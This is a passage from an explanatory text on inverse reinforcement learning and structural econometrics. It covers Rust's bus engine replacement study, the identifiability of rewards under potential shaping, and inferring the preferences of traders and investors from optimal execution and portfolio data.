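where $x'$ is next month's mileage and $V(x)$ is the value of arriving at mileage $x$ before the hidden factors are known. If both options are worth 0 on average, $V$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

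### The nested fixed point algorithm

These equations have no neat solution, so Rust couldn't write down a formula that turns replacement decisions into costs. His *nested fixed point algorithm* searches for the costs instead:

1. Estimate how far buses travel from the odometer readings. Rust divided mileage into 90 bins of 5,000 miles. The newer buses stayed in the same bin in 30% of months, moved up one bin in 69% and moved up two in 1%.
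2. Fix the discount factor, and guess $K$ and the rate at which running costs rise.
3. Solve the MDP for that guess, by finding the 90 values of $V$ that satisfy the equations above.
4. Compute the probability of replacement in each bin, and multiply together the probabilities of all the decisions that Zurcher made.
5. Adjust the guess in whatever direction raises this product and go back to step 3. Stop when no small change raises it any further.

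The product in step 4 is the same likelihood that appears in Bayes' rule, and Rust maximised it without a prior. The values in step 3 are a *fixed point* because putting them into the right-hand sides of the equations gives the same values back.

On an IBM PC of the time, solving the MDP once took about 60 seconds, and computing the likelihood and its slopes from some 16,000 monthly records took another 180 seconds. A search that tried 50 guesses at the costs would have taken over three hours, whereas a manager who already knew the costs could have computed the optimal policy in about a minute.

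### Costs and the demand for engines

Zurcher gave Rust records for 162 buses, covering December 1974 to May 1985. Rust fitted the model to the 104 newest buses, whose records contained 8,156 monthly decisions, only 60 of them replacements.

Zurcher replaced the engines on the most recent buses 57,600 miles sooner on average than those on the buses bought in 1975, even though a replacement cost more ($9,499 compared with $7,513). Rust's estimates attribute this to differences in running costs. Zurcher seems to have expected monthly costs to rise by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the engine of a recent bus, and by $1.70 on a 1975 one. At 300,000 miles, a recent bus would cost $225 a month more to run than it did with a new engine. Rust had no data on running costs or breakdowns, so he inferred these figures from the replacement decisions and used the known price of a replacement to convert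 them into dollars.

Few engines in the records got past 300,000 miles, and several cost functions fit the data about equally well but make very different predictions beyond that point. Rust showed Zurcher the competing curves for the chance of replacement and asked which looked most like his own behaviour. He picked the ones that level off at 7 or 8% a month.

Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead. A *myopic* manager, with $\beta = 0$, replaces an engine only when one month's extra running cost exceeds the full price of the replacement. With the round numbers used earlier, that would happen at 15 million miles. The myopic model fits the records only if running costs on the recent buses rise by about $126 per 5,000 miles, and even then it fits worse than a model with $\beta = 0.9999$. The evidence against the myopic model is not overwhelming, with p-values of 0.03 for the recent buses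 and 0.05 for the 1975 ones. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* corrected some data-processing errors and found slightly different estimates but essentially the same p-values.

Rust used the estimates to make a *counterfactual prediction* of how many engines the company would buy if the price changed. He changed $K$, solved the MDP again and calculated how often a bus would get a new engine in the long run. Repeating this for a range of prices gave a demand curve. The myopic and forward-looking models agree at the actual price of parts, $4,343, because Rust fitted both to decisions made at about that price. At other prices their predictions differ, and the myopic manager's demand responds much more strongly to price.

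The price had hardly changed, so a simple regression of replacements on price couldn't have produced this curve, and the records couldn't test it. The prediction depends on the model, which had at least one fault. It assumes that the hidden factors are unrelated from one month to the next once mileage is accounted for, and Rust's own test rejected this assumption for the recent buses, though not for the 1975 ones.

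### Reading values off choice frequencies

Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, showed how to estimate the costs without solving the MDP for every guess at their values. They reasoned that Zurcher has already solved it, and that his solution can be seen in how often he replaces engines at each mileage.

The bus problem makes this especially easy. The softmax formula can be rearranged to give

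$$V(x) = EU_x[\text{replace}] - \log P(\text{replace} \mid x)$$

Replacing an engine costs the same and resets the mileage to zero whatever the old engine's mileage, so the first term on the right is the same for every $x$. Differences in value between mileages can therefore be calculated directly from the replacement rates. Suppose Zurcher replaces 2% of engines a month at one mileage and 5% at a higher one. The value at the higher mileage is lower by $\log(0.05/0.02)$, or 0.92 units. On the recent buses a unit is worth about $810, so the difference is about $740.

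Putting this expression for $V$ into the earlier equations gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{keep} \mid x)}{P(\text{replace} \mid x)} = K - c(x) + \beta\Big(\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{replace} \mid x') \mid 0] - \mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{replace} \mid x') \mid x]\Big)$$

The observer can estimate every probability in this equation by counting. With $\beta$ fixed, only $K$ and the cost function are unknown, and fitting them is no harder than fitting a model of one-off choices. The economist Tyler Ransom estimates the bus model this way in under two minutes in his lecture slides, *Estimating Dynamic Models Without Solving Value Functions*.

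The different tasks need very different amounts of planning computation:

| Task | Number of times someone must solve the MDP |
|---|---|
| Decide when to replace engines | Once |
| Estimate costs by nested fixed point | Once for every guess |
| Estimate costs from choice frequencies | None |
| Predict behaviour in new conditions | Once for each set of conditions |

The saving matters more as problems grow. Rawat points out that economists can use exact dynamic programming only on problems that are small or that they can make small, and a method that repeats the computation for every guess reaches that limit sooner.

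Counting requires enough decisions in every state. Above 300,000 miles, Zurcher's observed replacement rate in a bin can be 0 or 1 depending on what happened to a single bus, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an observer has to smooth the rates or pool neighbouring mileages. As the last row of the table shows, predicting demand at a new price still requires solving the MDP, because the old frequencies describe behaviour at the old price.

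Economists call models like Rust's *dynamic discrete choice* models. Machine-learning researchers working on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) arrived at the same equations, often by assuming that an agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for *entropy*, which measures how random its choices are. This assumption gives softmax choice and the same logarithm in the formula for $V$.

Recent work brings the two fields together. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model*, treat them as a single problem of fitting a function to a fixed record of decisions, without first estimating the transition probabilities. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) teaches the foundations of both together. *Bus engine replacement* (2026) uses the software package econirl to run several estimators on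 the same 500 simulated histories of a simplified bus problem. Because the histories are simulated, researchers know the true costs and can check whether each estimator recovers them. They can't do this for Zurcher, whose true costs are unknown.

### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

More than one reward function can fit the same replacement records, and faster computation doesn't change that. If every action earns zero, every policy is optimal, so a reward of zero is consistent with anything Zurcher might do. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal, which always includes the zero reward. To choose among the rest, they looked for a reward that made the observed policy better than its alternatives by a wide margin. This is a sensible way to break ties, but it isn't evidence about what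 the agent wants.

If we assume Zurcher's choices follow a softmax, we can rule out a zero reward, because he would then have replaced engines in half of all months, and he did so in 0.7% of them. In general, we can learn more from a noisy agent than from a perfect one, because a perfect optimiser's choices show only which action is best, while the frequencies of a softmax agent's choices also show how much better it is. But many different rewards can produce exactly the same choice probabilities.

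Consider an engine with only two conditions, fresh and worn. A fresh engine becomes worn after one month of running, and a worn one stays worn. A replacement provides a fresh engine for the next month. The discount factor is 0.5, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Here are two possible rewards for the manager:

| | Costly wear | Harmless wear |
|---|---|---|
| Run a fresh engine | 0 | −1 |
| Run a worn engine | −2 | −1 |
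| Replace a fresh engine | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Replace a worn engine | −3.5 | −1.5 |

The first manager pays extra to run a worn engine. The second pays the same to run any engine, but less to replace a worn one than a fresh one.

Under costly wear, keeping a worn engine forever is worth $-2 - 1 - 0.5 - \dots = -4$. Replacing it costs 3.5 now and provides a fresh engine next month. A fresh engine costs nothing to run for a month and then becomes a worn one, so its value is −4 halved by discounting, or −2. Because the fresh engine arrives next month, discounting halves its value again, and replacing is worth $-3.5 - 1 = -4.5$. Under harmless wear, the same calculation gives −2 for keeping and −2.5 for replacing. Both managers therefore prefer keeping a worn engine by 0.5, and both prefer keeping a fresh one by 2.5. Their softmax probabilities also match, so an observer could not tell the managers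 apart by their decisions, however many were recorded.

The second reward comes from the first by *potential shaping*. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add

$$\beta\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The additions nearly cancel along any course of events, because each state's potential enters once on arrival and leaves again on the next step. What remains depends on the starting state, which the agent can no longer change. In the example, the potential is 0 for a fresh engine and −2 for a worn one. Running a fresh engine, for instance, goes from 0 to $0 + 0.5 \times (-2) - 0 = -1$.

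Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential shaping never changes the optimal policy. They also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other kind of change is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the MDP. They were concerned with the forward problem, where an engineer can use shaping to add hints to a reward and help a machine learn faster without changing the optimal policy. But an observer trying to infer the reward cannot distinguish the original from a shaped version from optimal actions alone.

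For a softmax agent in a known environment, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how large the ambiguity is. Choose any function $v$ of the state at all. Then the reward

$$U(s,a) = \log C(a;s) + v(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,v(s')$$

produces the observed choice probabilities $C(a;s)$, and $v$ turns out to be the agent's value function. A count shows why. With 90 mileage bins and two actions, the reward has 180 numbers in it. The choices reveal one probability per bin, so 90 numbers remain free.

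Rust removed most of this freedom by assuming that a replacement costs the same at every mileage. This rules out the harmless-wear manager and any other potential that differs between states, because each would make the replacement cost vary with mileage. Machine-learning researchers call an action whose reward the observer already knows an *anchor action*. Rust's assumption is plausible and invoices give it some support, but the replacement decisions alone couldn't have confirmed it.

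### The discount factor

Even with that assumption, the observer doesn't learn how patient the manager is. In the two-condition example, a myopic manager who pays 2 to run a worn engine and 2.5 for any replacement prefers keeping a fresh engine by 2.5 and a worn one by 0.5. This manager therefore behaves the same way as the earlier one, who had a discount factor of 0.5 and paid more for a replacement.

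The bus data show the same thing. This table gives Rust's log-likelihoods for the recent buses, where a higher number means a better fit:

| Form of the running cost | $\beta = 0.9999$ | $\beta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −132.389 | −134.747 |
| Cubic curve | −131.063 | −131.177 |
| Any function of mileage | −110.832 | −110.832 |

The forward-looking model fits better than the myopic one if running costs are assumed to be linear in mileage. With a cubic cost curve, the two models fit nearly equally well. With no restriction on the curve, they fit equally well, because the observer can choose a cost for each mileage bin to match the replacement rate there. Rust's evidence that Zurcher looked ahead therefore depends on restricting the cost function. Rust defended the conclusion with outside knowledge, since a myopic Zurcher would have to believe that running costs rise implausibly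 steeply.

Infinitely many combinations of discount factor, reward and beliefs about transitions fit the same behaviour unless the modeller makes strong assumptions about the form of the model. In *Has Dynamic Programming Improved Decision Making?*, Rust (2019) cites his own 1994 work and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) for this result. The bus study assumed that Zurcher's beliefs about mileage matched the odometer records. Cao and colleagues add that many IRL methods implicitly assume a myopic agent, because they make the probability of an action depend only on its immediate reward.

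### When the ambiguity matters

An observer who wants only to copy the manager can ignore this ambiguity. The same action is best in every state whether wear is costly or harmless, so a computer that maximised either reward would run the garage just as the manager does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test, by which ambiguity does not matter for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result.

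Now suppose a supplier brings out an engine that never wears, at the same price, and the old engine in the bus is worn. Should we expect the manager to replace it?

| Value with a worn engine | Keep | Replace | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly wear, ordinary engines | −4 | −4.5 | Keep |
| Harmless wear, ordinary engines | −2 | −2.5 | Keep |
| Costly wear, engines that never wear | −3.75 | −3.5 | Replace |
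| Harmless wear, engines that never wear | −2 | −2.5 | Keep |

The first manager buys the new engine because it will never cost anything extra to run. (Keeping the old engine is now worth −3.75 because this manager would then replace it next month.) The second manager never minded wear, so has no reason to buy the new engine. Both predictions are consistent with the old garage's records, however many an observer has.

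This is consistent with the theorem about potential shaping, which holds for every MDP. In the theorem, the extra reward is attached to the move from one state to another, whereas in the table, the second manager's charge of 1 is for running a fresh engine, whatever happens next. If the charge were for the engine becoming worn, it would disappear with the new engine, and the two managers would agree again. In the old garage, running a fresh engine always wears it, so nobody can tell whether the charge is for the running or the wear.

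Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that depend on the next state. Wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can imply any expected reward in the new environment. In the old garage, no engine stayed fresh after a month of running, so the records don't show how much the manager would value that.

Some predictions are safer, such as the response to a known rise in the price of an engine. The observer subtracts the same amount from both rewards, which still differ only by potential shaping, so both predict the same response. Rust's demand curve is a prediction of this kind, but it still depends on the discount factor, which is ambiguous, so his two curves diverge.

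Cao and colleagues relate the problem to Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic forecasting. People adapt their decision rules to their circumstances, so a forecaster who has learned only their old rules can't predict what they will do when a government changes its policy.

### Watching the agent in a second environment

One solution is to observe choices in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues prove that two sets of choice probabilities, from agents with the same reward but different transition probabilities or discount factors, usually identify that reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect any choice.

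In the example, watching the manager with both kinds of engine is enough. A rival reward would have to differ from the true one by potential shaping in both the old garage and the new one, possibly with a different potential in each. Running a fresh engine leads to different states in the two garages, and the only potentials that meet both requirements assign the same number to fresh and worn engines. Watching a second manager with the same costs and a discount factor of 0.9 would work equally well if the observer knew both discount factors.

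Two environments don't always suffice. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that they fail exactly when some potential in the first environment and some potential in the second, not both trivial, turn the true reward into the same rival reward. Even when two environments do suffice, if they are nearly alike, a small error in the estimated choice probabilities can produce a large error in the reward. It is also hard to be sure that the reward stayed the same, since a manager may feel differently about breakdowns in a different city.

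### Explaining decisions and improving them

If the costs that Rust inferred are right, an adviser could not have improved Zurcher's decisions, because Rust inferred them by assuming that those decisions were already the best available. In his 2019 review, Rust makes this point about structural estimation in general. He connects it to his difficulty in finding firms that use dynamic programming to make decisions, even though economists constantly use it to explain what people and firms do. The chief risk officer of the investment company BlackRock told him that he knew of no uses on his side of the firm. Rust blames the size of realistic problems and the difficulty of writing them down, and thinks that many firms make avoidable mistakes.

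In one of his examples, which is close to the bus problem, a large Korean car-rental company sold its cars after about 2.7 years. An economist using the bus study's method would have asked what costs made this optimal, and might have inferred a strong dislike of old cars. Sungjin Cho and Rust (2010) instead solved the forward problem, without assuming that the company was right. They estimated costs and revenues from its accounts and calculated which policy would maximize profit. That policy was to keep cars about twice as long and rent the older ones at a discount, which they predicted would raise profits by 18% to 140%, depending on the car model.

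The company tried a version of this at four rural locations, discounting rentals of cars more than two years old by 20%. Average rental revenue there was 12% higher than at six locations that kept the old policy, and the company also spent less on replacing cars. The experiment was small and tested the discount and the delayed replacement together. Still, it gave direct evidence that the old policy was not the best one, which fitting costs to that policy could not have provided.

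This approach needs a goal that the adviser can measure. Without one, the adviser can't tell whether a gap between actual and optimal behaviour is a mistake or reflects a different goal. David Romer (2006) used dynamic programming to study fourth downs in American football, when a team must choose between kicking and trying to keep the ball. Teams kicked far more often than they should have if they wanted only to win. This may have been a mistake, or they may also have wanted something else, such as to spare their fans a failed gamble. Rust reports that teams have since become more willing to try to keep the ball, which suggests that at least part of the gap was a mistake. A later section covers the errors that people repeatedly make when they plan.

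The most successful application that Rust knew of solved the inverse problem and then the forward problem. Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair (2011) studied 87 sales agents at a maker of contact lenses, who earned commission on sales between a quarterly quota and a ceiling. Sales were low early in each quarter and jumped as agents approached their quotas. Misra and Nair inferred from these patterns how much each agent disliked effort. They then predicted how the agents would respond to commission schemes the company had never tried, and searched for the most profitable one.

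The company rejected a separate plan for each agent as bad for morale, but in January 2009 it adopted a simpler common plan that the researchers recommended, without quotas or ceilings. Revenue rose by 9%, or about $12 million a year. This compares revenue before and after the change, with no control group, so other changes may have contributed. But the new plan started during a deep recession, which makes a lucky rise in sales less likely.

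## Selling a block of shares, and reading another trader's sales

A fund that sells a million shares in one company lowers their price, because buyers reduce their bids as they notice the selling. Harold Zurcher bought too few bus engines to have a similar effect on their price. The fund can limit the effect by selling slowly, but then it holds the shares for longer and the price may fall for some other reason. Financial economists call the choice of how fast to sell *optimal execution*.

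### Choosing how fast to sell

Bertsimas and Lo (1998), in *Optimal Control of Execution Costs*, used dynamic programming to find the cheapest way, on average, to trade a fixed number of shares in a fixed number of periods. In the simplest case the trader sells the same number in every period. Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, added the trader's dislike of risk. With one decision a day, their model is an MDP:

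- The state is the number of shares $x$ still to sell and the number of days left. (It also includes the current price, but the best policy turns out to ignore it.)
- The action is the number of shares $n$ to sell today.
- The number of shares falls to $x-n$, and the price takes a random step with standard deviation $\sigma$, its *volatility*.
- The cost of the day is $\eta n^2 + \lambda\sigma^2(x-n)^2$.

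The first part of the cost is *market impact*. Selling $n$ shares in a day lowers the price the trader gets by $\eta n$, and the trader loses that amount on each of the $n$ shares. The second part is the risk of holding the remaining shares until the next day. The constant $\lambda$ is the trader's risk aversion, which is how many dollars of average cost the trader would pay to remove one squared dollar of variance. Selling also lowers the price permanently, but in this model the cost of that drop is nearly the same for every schedule.

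Selling one more share today, and one fewer tomorrow, raises today's impact cost and lowers both tomorrow's impact cost and the risk in between. At the best schedule these effects cancel, which requires

$$n_{\text{today}} - n_{\text{tomorrow}} = \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{\eta}\,(\text{shares held in between})$$

If the trader can sell continuously, starts with $X$ shares and must finish by time $T$, the number left at time $t$ is

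$$x(t) = X\,\frac{\sinh(k(T-t))}{\sinh(kT)}, \qquad k^2 = \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{\eta}$$

where $\sinh$ is the hyperbolic sine, $(e^z - e^{-z})/2$. A large $k$ means an early rush to sell. As $k$ approaches zero the curve becomes a straight line, which is the solution for a trader who doesn't mind risk.

Almgren and Chriss give the example of a million shares at \$50 each, to be sold in five days. The price moves by about \$0.95 a day, selling a million shares in one day would lower the price by \$2.50, and $\lambda$ is one per million dollars. Then $k$ is about 0.6 a day and $kT$ is about 3. Their cost model gives these results:

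| Schedule | Thousands of shares left after days 1 to 4 | Average cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell everything on day 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | \$2.56 million | \$0 |
| Follow the formula | 546, 294, 151, 64 | \$0.90 million | \$0.61 million |
| Sell 200,000 a day | 800, 600, 400, 200 | \$0.66 million | \$1.04 million |

In the middle row's policy, the trader sells 45% of the remaining shares with five days left, 46% with four, 49% with three, 58% with two, and everything on the last day. These percentages don't depend on how many shares the trader has, because impact cost and variance both grow with the square of the quantity. They don't depend on the price either, because each day's price change is unrelated to the last. The trader can therefore fix the whole schedule in advance.

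### What a half-finished sale reveals

Now an observer watches another fund sell. The observer knows how many shares the fund started with and that it has five days, and sees that 32.4% of them are left at half-time. Putting $t = T/2$ into the formula gives

$$\frac{x(T/2)}{X} = \frac{\sinh(kT/2)}{\sinh(kT)} = \frac{1}{2\cosh(kT/2)}$$

so $kT = 2$, and $k$ is 0.4 a day. The observer has learned that $\lambda\sigma^2/\eta$ is 0.16, but that is a ratio of three unknown numbers. Watching the rest of the sale adds nothing about them. The model predicts that 58.7% of the shares were left after a quarter of the time and that 14.4% will be left after three quarters, so these observations test the model without separating its parts.

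The $\sigma$ and $\eta$ in the formula are the trader's own expectations, since the trader acts on those. At least three quite different traders would therefore sell in the same way:

| Trader | Daily price movement expected | Price drop expected from selling a million shares in a day | $\lambda$, per million dollars | Left at half-time | Left at half-time if all expect \$1.50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
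| Timid, expects calm | \$1 | \$2.50 | 0.4 | 32.4% | 21.3% |
| Bold, expects turbulence | \$2 | \$2.50 | 0.1 | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| Bold, expects plenty of buyers | \$1 | \$0.63 | 0.1 | 32.4% | 21.3% |

Observers usually avoid this problem by assuming that the trader's beliefs match market data, as Rust did with Zurcher and the odometer readings. If the observer measures a volatility of \$1 and an impact of \$2.50, all three traders seem to have a $\lambda$ of 0.4. That is right for the first and four times too high for the other two. Errors about volatility distort the estimate especially strongly because the formula squares volatility.

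An observer could also wait for volatility to change. The last column of the table shows what happens if an exchange publishes a forecast of \$1.50 a day and everyone believes it. The timid trader speeds up and the trader who expected turbulence slows down. But the third trader still sells exactly like the first, so the observer also needs to know what each of them believes about impact. If news instead doubles the volatility each trader expected, all three double their $k$ and have 13.3% of their shares unsold at half-time, so knowing only that volatility has risen is not enough to tell them apart.

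Scheduled news is more useful, because the observer can also learn something about what the trader expects from how the trader behaves beforehand. Almgren and Chriss work out the best schedule when an earnings announcement will change volatility in one of several known ways. The trader follows one fixed schedule before the announcement and another afterwards, and the first generally differs from the one the trader would have followed with no announcement coming.

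A trader's expectations about the price can also mislead an observer. Suppose the trader in Almgren and Chriss's example expects the share to gain two cents a day. In their solution, the trader then holds back a number of extra shares that doesn't depend on the size of the sale. Halfway through the time allowed for a million-share sale, this raises the unsold portion only from 21.3% to 21.9%. In a sale of 20,000 shares, it raises it to 53%. Without the expected gain, no positive $\lambda$ leaves more than half unsold at that point, so an observer who ignored the trader's optimism would conclude that the trader enjoys risk. Comparing large sales with small ones would reveal the mistake.

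The trader's response to price changes is another clue, which a single half-time figure can't capture. Almgren and Chriss's trader doesn't respond to them, but this depends on measuring risk with the same $\lambda$ throughout the sale. *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Execution via a Conditional Value-at-Risk Objective* (2022) reviews work on traders whose risk aversion varies with wealth. After the price moves in their favour, traders who become more risk-averse as they get richer sell faster, and those who become less risk-averse sell more slowly.

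### Experiments with known rewards

Most inferences about real traders can't be checked, because nobody outside the firm knows what the trader wanted. Roa-Vicens, Chtourou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Limit Order Book Dynamics*, avoided this problem by simulating both the market and the trader. A *limit order book* is an exchange's list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. The simulated book had one price on each side, and the traders were an expert, who solved the resulting MDP exactly, and three background traders, who placed orders partly at random. The expert had one of two rewards. The first counted the expert's completed trades. The second also penalised large holdings or large debts of shares, and flattened out at higher values, as a risk-averse person's utility does.

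The researchers then tried three IRL methods on between 512 and 16,384 demonstrations. All three did fairly well on the first reward. The method that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of state features did much worse on the second. The other two, which use Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks, can fit curved rewards and came much closer.

The researchers computed the best policy for the inferred reward and measured how much of the true reward that policy lost. They knew the true reward but did not score the methods by how closely they matched it, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. Their measure is a fair test of whether the inferred reward is good enough to act on in the same market. As the example of the worn bus engine showed, it gives little evidence of what the expert would do in a different one.

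A second experiment came closer to that question. Roa-Vicens, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial recovery of agent rewards from latent spaces*, trained a neural network to imitate the order book for shares in the Chinese company Tencent, using 60 trading days from early 2018. Inside this artificial market they trained three trading programs by reinforcement learning, and these served as the experts. They then compared two ways of learning from the experts' trades. *Adversarial imitation* trains one network to act like the expert and another to spot the difference, and produces only a policy. *Adversarial IRL* arranges the second network so that an estimate of the expert's reward can be read from it. The researchers tested the resulting policies on market data from the following 20 trading days:

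| Expert's training method | Expert's return | Share regained by adversarial IRL | Share regained by imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic | 5,047 | 48% | 31% |
| Deep Q-learning | 4,177 | 51% | 38% |
| Policy gradient | 1,483 | 85% | 69% |

Adversarial IRL did better each time, which fits the idea that a reward carries over to new conditions better than a copied policy does. But it earned only about half of what the two stronger experts did. Like the first experiment, this one measured returns and did not compare the inferred rewards with the true ones.

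Someone who wants only to trade well may not need a reward. *FlowHFT* (2025) trains a single model to imitate expert strategies in different simulated market conditions, and adds a search that adjusts the actions where the experts were suboptimal. This is a forward problem, so trading better than the experts counts as a success.

### Recognising real traders

Yang, Qiao and colleagues, in *Gaussian Process-Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification*, used a month of audit records for the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. The records showed the account behind every order, change and cancellation. Regulators can get such records, but other traders can't.

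They described the market with five variables. Four measured the balance between buy and sell orders at different distances from the current price, and the fifth was the trader's position. Each variable could be low, neutral or high, which makes $3^5 = 243$ states. The trader's actions were to place or cancel orders at various prices, or to trade immediately. For each of the ten busiest accounts, the researchers took 80 samples of behaviour and inferred a reward function from each sample. They then trained a classifier to identify which of two accounts a reward function came from.

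The classifier was right 96.5% of the time when it used rewards from a Gaussian-process method, and 60.4% of the time when it used rewards from a linear method based on Ng and Russell's. Guessing would score 50%. The linear method assumes that a trader always does the same thing in the same state and that the observer has seen every state, but neither was true of these records.

Yang and colleagues knew which account each sample came from, so their classification results are reliable, but they did not know any trader's true reward. An inferred reward function can be wrong and still identify an account, as long as its errors are consistent for each account and differ between accounts. Such a function is enough for a regulator who wants to recognise a strategy, but it would not be enough to predict how a trader would respond to a new tax on cancelled orders.

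Halperin and Feldshteyn (2018), in *Market Self-Learning of Signals, Impact and Optimal Trading*, treated the whole stock market as one agent. It stands for the sum of all investors, tries to balance return against risk, and does so imperfectly. Nobody can observe its trades separately from the prices they produce, so the authors put a simple trading rule into a model of prices and fitted the combination. In the result, the market value $x$ of a company moves towards a level $\theta$ that depends on some signals $z$, such as recent average prices:

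$$\Delta x = \kappa\, x\,(\theta(z) - x)\,\Delta t + \text{noise}$$

They fitted this to daily values of the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index from 2010 to 2017. When they used each company's actual next-day return as a signal, the fit was stable and left almost no noise, as expected. With moving averages as the signals, the estimates were substantially different and less stable. Some estimates of $\kappa$ were negative, meaning that the company's value was moving away from its supposed target.

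There is no true reward to compare with here, and there probably could not be one. Halperin and Feldshteyn point out that one can ignore where the equation came from and estimate it as an ordinary statistical model. A good fit would therefore be evidence that values return to some level, but not that the market as a whole is pursuing a goal.

### Risk preferences from portfolios

An investor's holdings are ambiguous in the same way as a half-finished sale. Suppose an investor with risk tolerance $r$ can put money in one risky asset with expected return $c$ and variance $q$. In the standard model, the best holding is $rc/q$, so an optimist with low risk tolerance may hold the same amount as a pessimist with high risk tolerance.

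In *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization*, Yu, Wang and Dong (2020) take the expected returns and variances from market prices and solve for $r$, updating the estimate whenever a new portfolio arrives. They first chose values of $r$, computed the best portfolios, and recovered the values from those portfolios almost perfectly. This test shows that the algorithm works, but they used the same returns and variances to compute the portfolios and to recover $r$, so the test could not detect an error caused by an investor's mistaken beliefs. In a harder test, they used 20 months of portfolios chosen by a reinforcement-learning program, and the estimates were consistent with the risk settings they had given it. They also applied the method to ten years of mutual fund holdings, but nobody knows the true risk tolerance of those funds, so they could only compare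 their estimates with other measures of risk.

In *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data*, Cha, Pham and colleagues (2025) tried to infer investors' risk aversion, sensitivity to trading costs and willingness to give up returns for environmental reasons, all at once. They proved that risk aversion and sensitivity to trading costs have a unique solution if market conditions vary enough, no two assets are interchangeable and the observer fixes a scale. They then simulated investors who chose among ten assets 100 times, and tried to recover the investors' preferences from those choices.

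True risk aversion ranged from 1 to 10. The estimates were too high by 4.3 on average, and their 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. True trading costs ranged from 0 to 0.5, and the estimates were too low by 0.26 on average. Cha and colleagues still count trading costs as a success because the confidence intervals for them always contained the true value. So a proof of identifiability did not guarantee a usable estimate from 100 decisions, even with simulated investors who fitted the model.

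### Traders who know that others are watching

So far the observer has had no effect on the trader. In a real market, anyone who works out that a fund has more shares to sell can sell first and buy back more cheaply once the fund has pushed the price down.

In Almgren and Chriss's example, a rival can use three days of sales to work out the fund's deadline and how many shares it has left. The fund sells about 454,000 shares on the first day, 252,000 on the second and 143,000 on the third. Under their formula, the sales on the days before and after any given day add up to a fixed multiple of that day's sales, here $(454+143)/252$, or 2.37. A rival who knows only the formula and these three sales can carry the pattern forward to get about 87,000 shares on day four and 63,000 on day five. After that the calculated sales stop falling. Sales under this policy fall every day until the deadline,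 so day five must be the last, and the fund has about 150,000 shares left after day three.

The fund could hide its deadline by selling 200,000 shares a day, since rivals can't tell from a constant rate when the sale will end. With risk priced at the fund's own $\lambda$, this costs about \$470,000 more than the optimal schedule. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much money rivals would take from the fund if they knew the deadline. The MDP can't represent this, because its impact coefficient doesn't depend on what rivals have guessed. A model that includes the rivals must have their beliefs in its state, and the fund must consider how each sale would change those beliefs.

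The rivals' inference depends in turn on how much hiding they expect. Albert Kyle solved a small version of this problem in 1985, in a model that Almgren and Chriss mention as related research. An insider knows what a share is worth, while a dealer estimates its value at \$50, with a standard deviation of \$2. The dealer sees only the total of the insider's order and other people's random orders, and sets the price equal to the share's expected value given that total. The random orders have a standard deviation of 10,000 shares.

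Suppose the dealer expects the insider to sell 10,000 shares for every dollar by which the share is overpriced. By Bayes' rule, the dealer should then lower the price by 0.8 cents for every 100 shares sold. But if the dealer does that, the insider does best to sell only 6,250 shares per dollar. A dealer who foresees this will lower the price more for each sale, so the insider will sell even less. The process settles at 5,000 shares per dollar and one cent per 100 shares, where each is responding correctly to the other. If the share is really worth \$48, the insider sells 10,000 shares and the price falls from \$50 to \$49 on average. The variance of the dealer's estimate of the share's value falls by half however many random orders there are, because the insider trades more when there are more random orders to hide the trades.

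Ordinary IRL leaves out this adjustment. It assumes the agent is solving a fixed MDP and treats departures from the best action as mistakes unrelated to the observer. A trader who wants to mislead will depart from the best action in whichever direction the observer is likely to misread. In *spoofing*, for example, a trader who wants to buy places large sell orders, waits for the price to drop and cancels the orders before anyone accepts them. An observer who takes every order as sincere will infer that the trader wants to sell, and will grow more confident with each fake order.

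*Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification* (2021) justifies studying an opponent on the grounds that a player who recognises an overly aggressive opponent can set a trap. An opponent who expects to be studied may therefore gain by pretending to be aggressive. To allow for this, the observer has to include the wish to deceive among the possible goals and work out what an agent with that goal would do given the observer's own method. This requires solving a game for each candidate description, whereas ordinary IRL solves an MDP for each.

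A regulator has some protection against fake orders, because the audit records link orders to accounts and show which orders the trader cancelled. Faking is also expensive when other traders may accept the fake orders. Yang and colleagues mention opponents who do all they can to hide their reward function, but they did not test their classifier on accounts trying to avoid recognition.

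## Watching someone look for a food truck

A student walking to lunch can't see the whole campus, and what he knows about it changes as he goes, so an observer has to keep track of his beliefs as well as his preferences. His actions should still be easier to interpret than a trader's, because he has no reason to mislead anybody.

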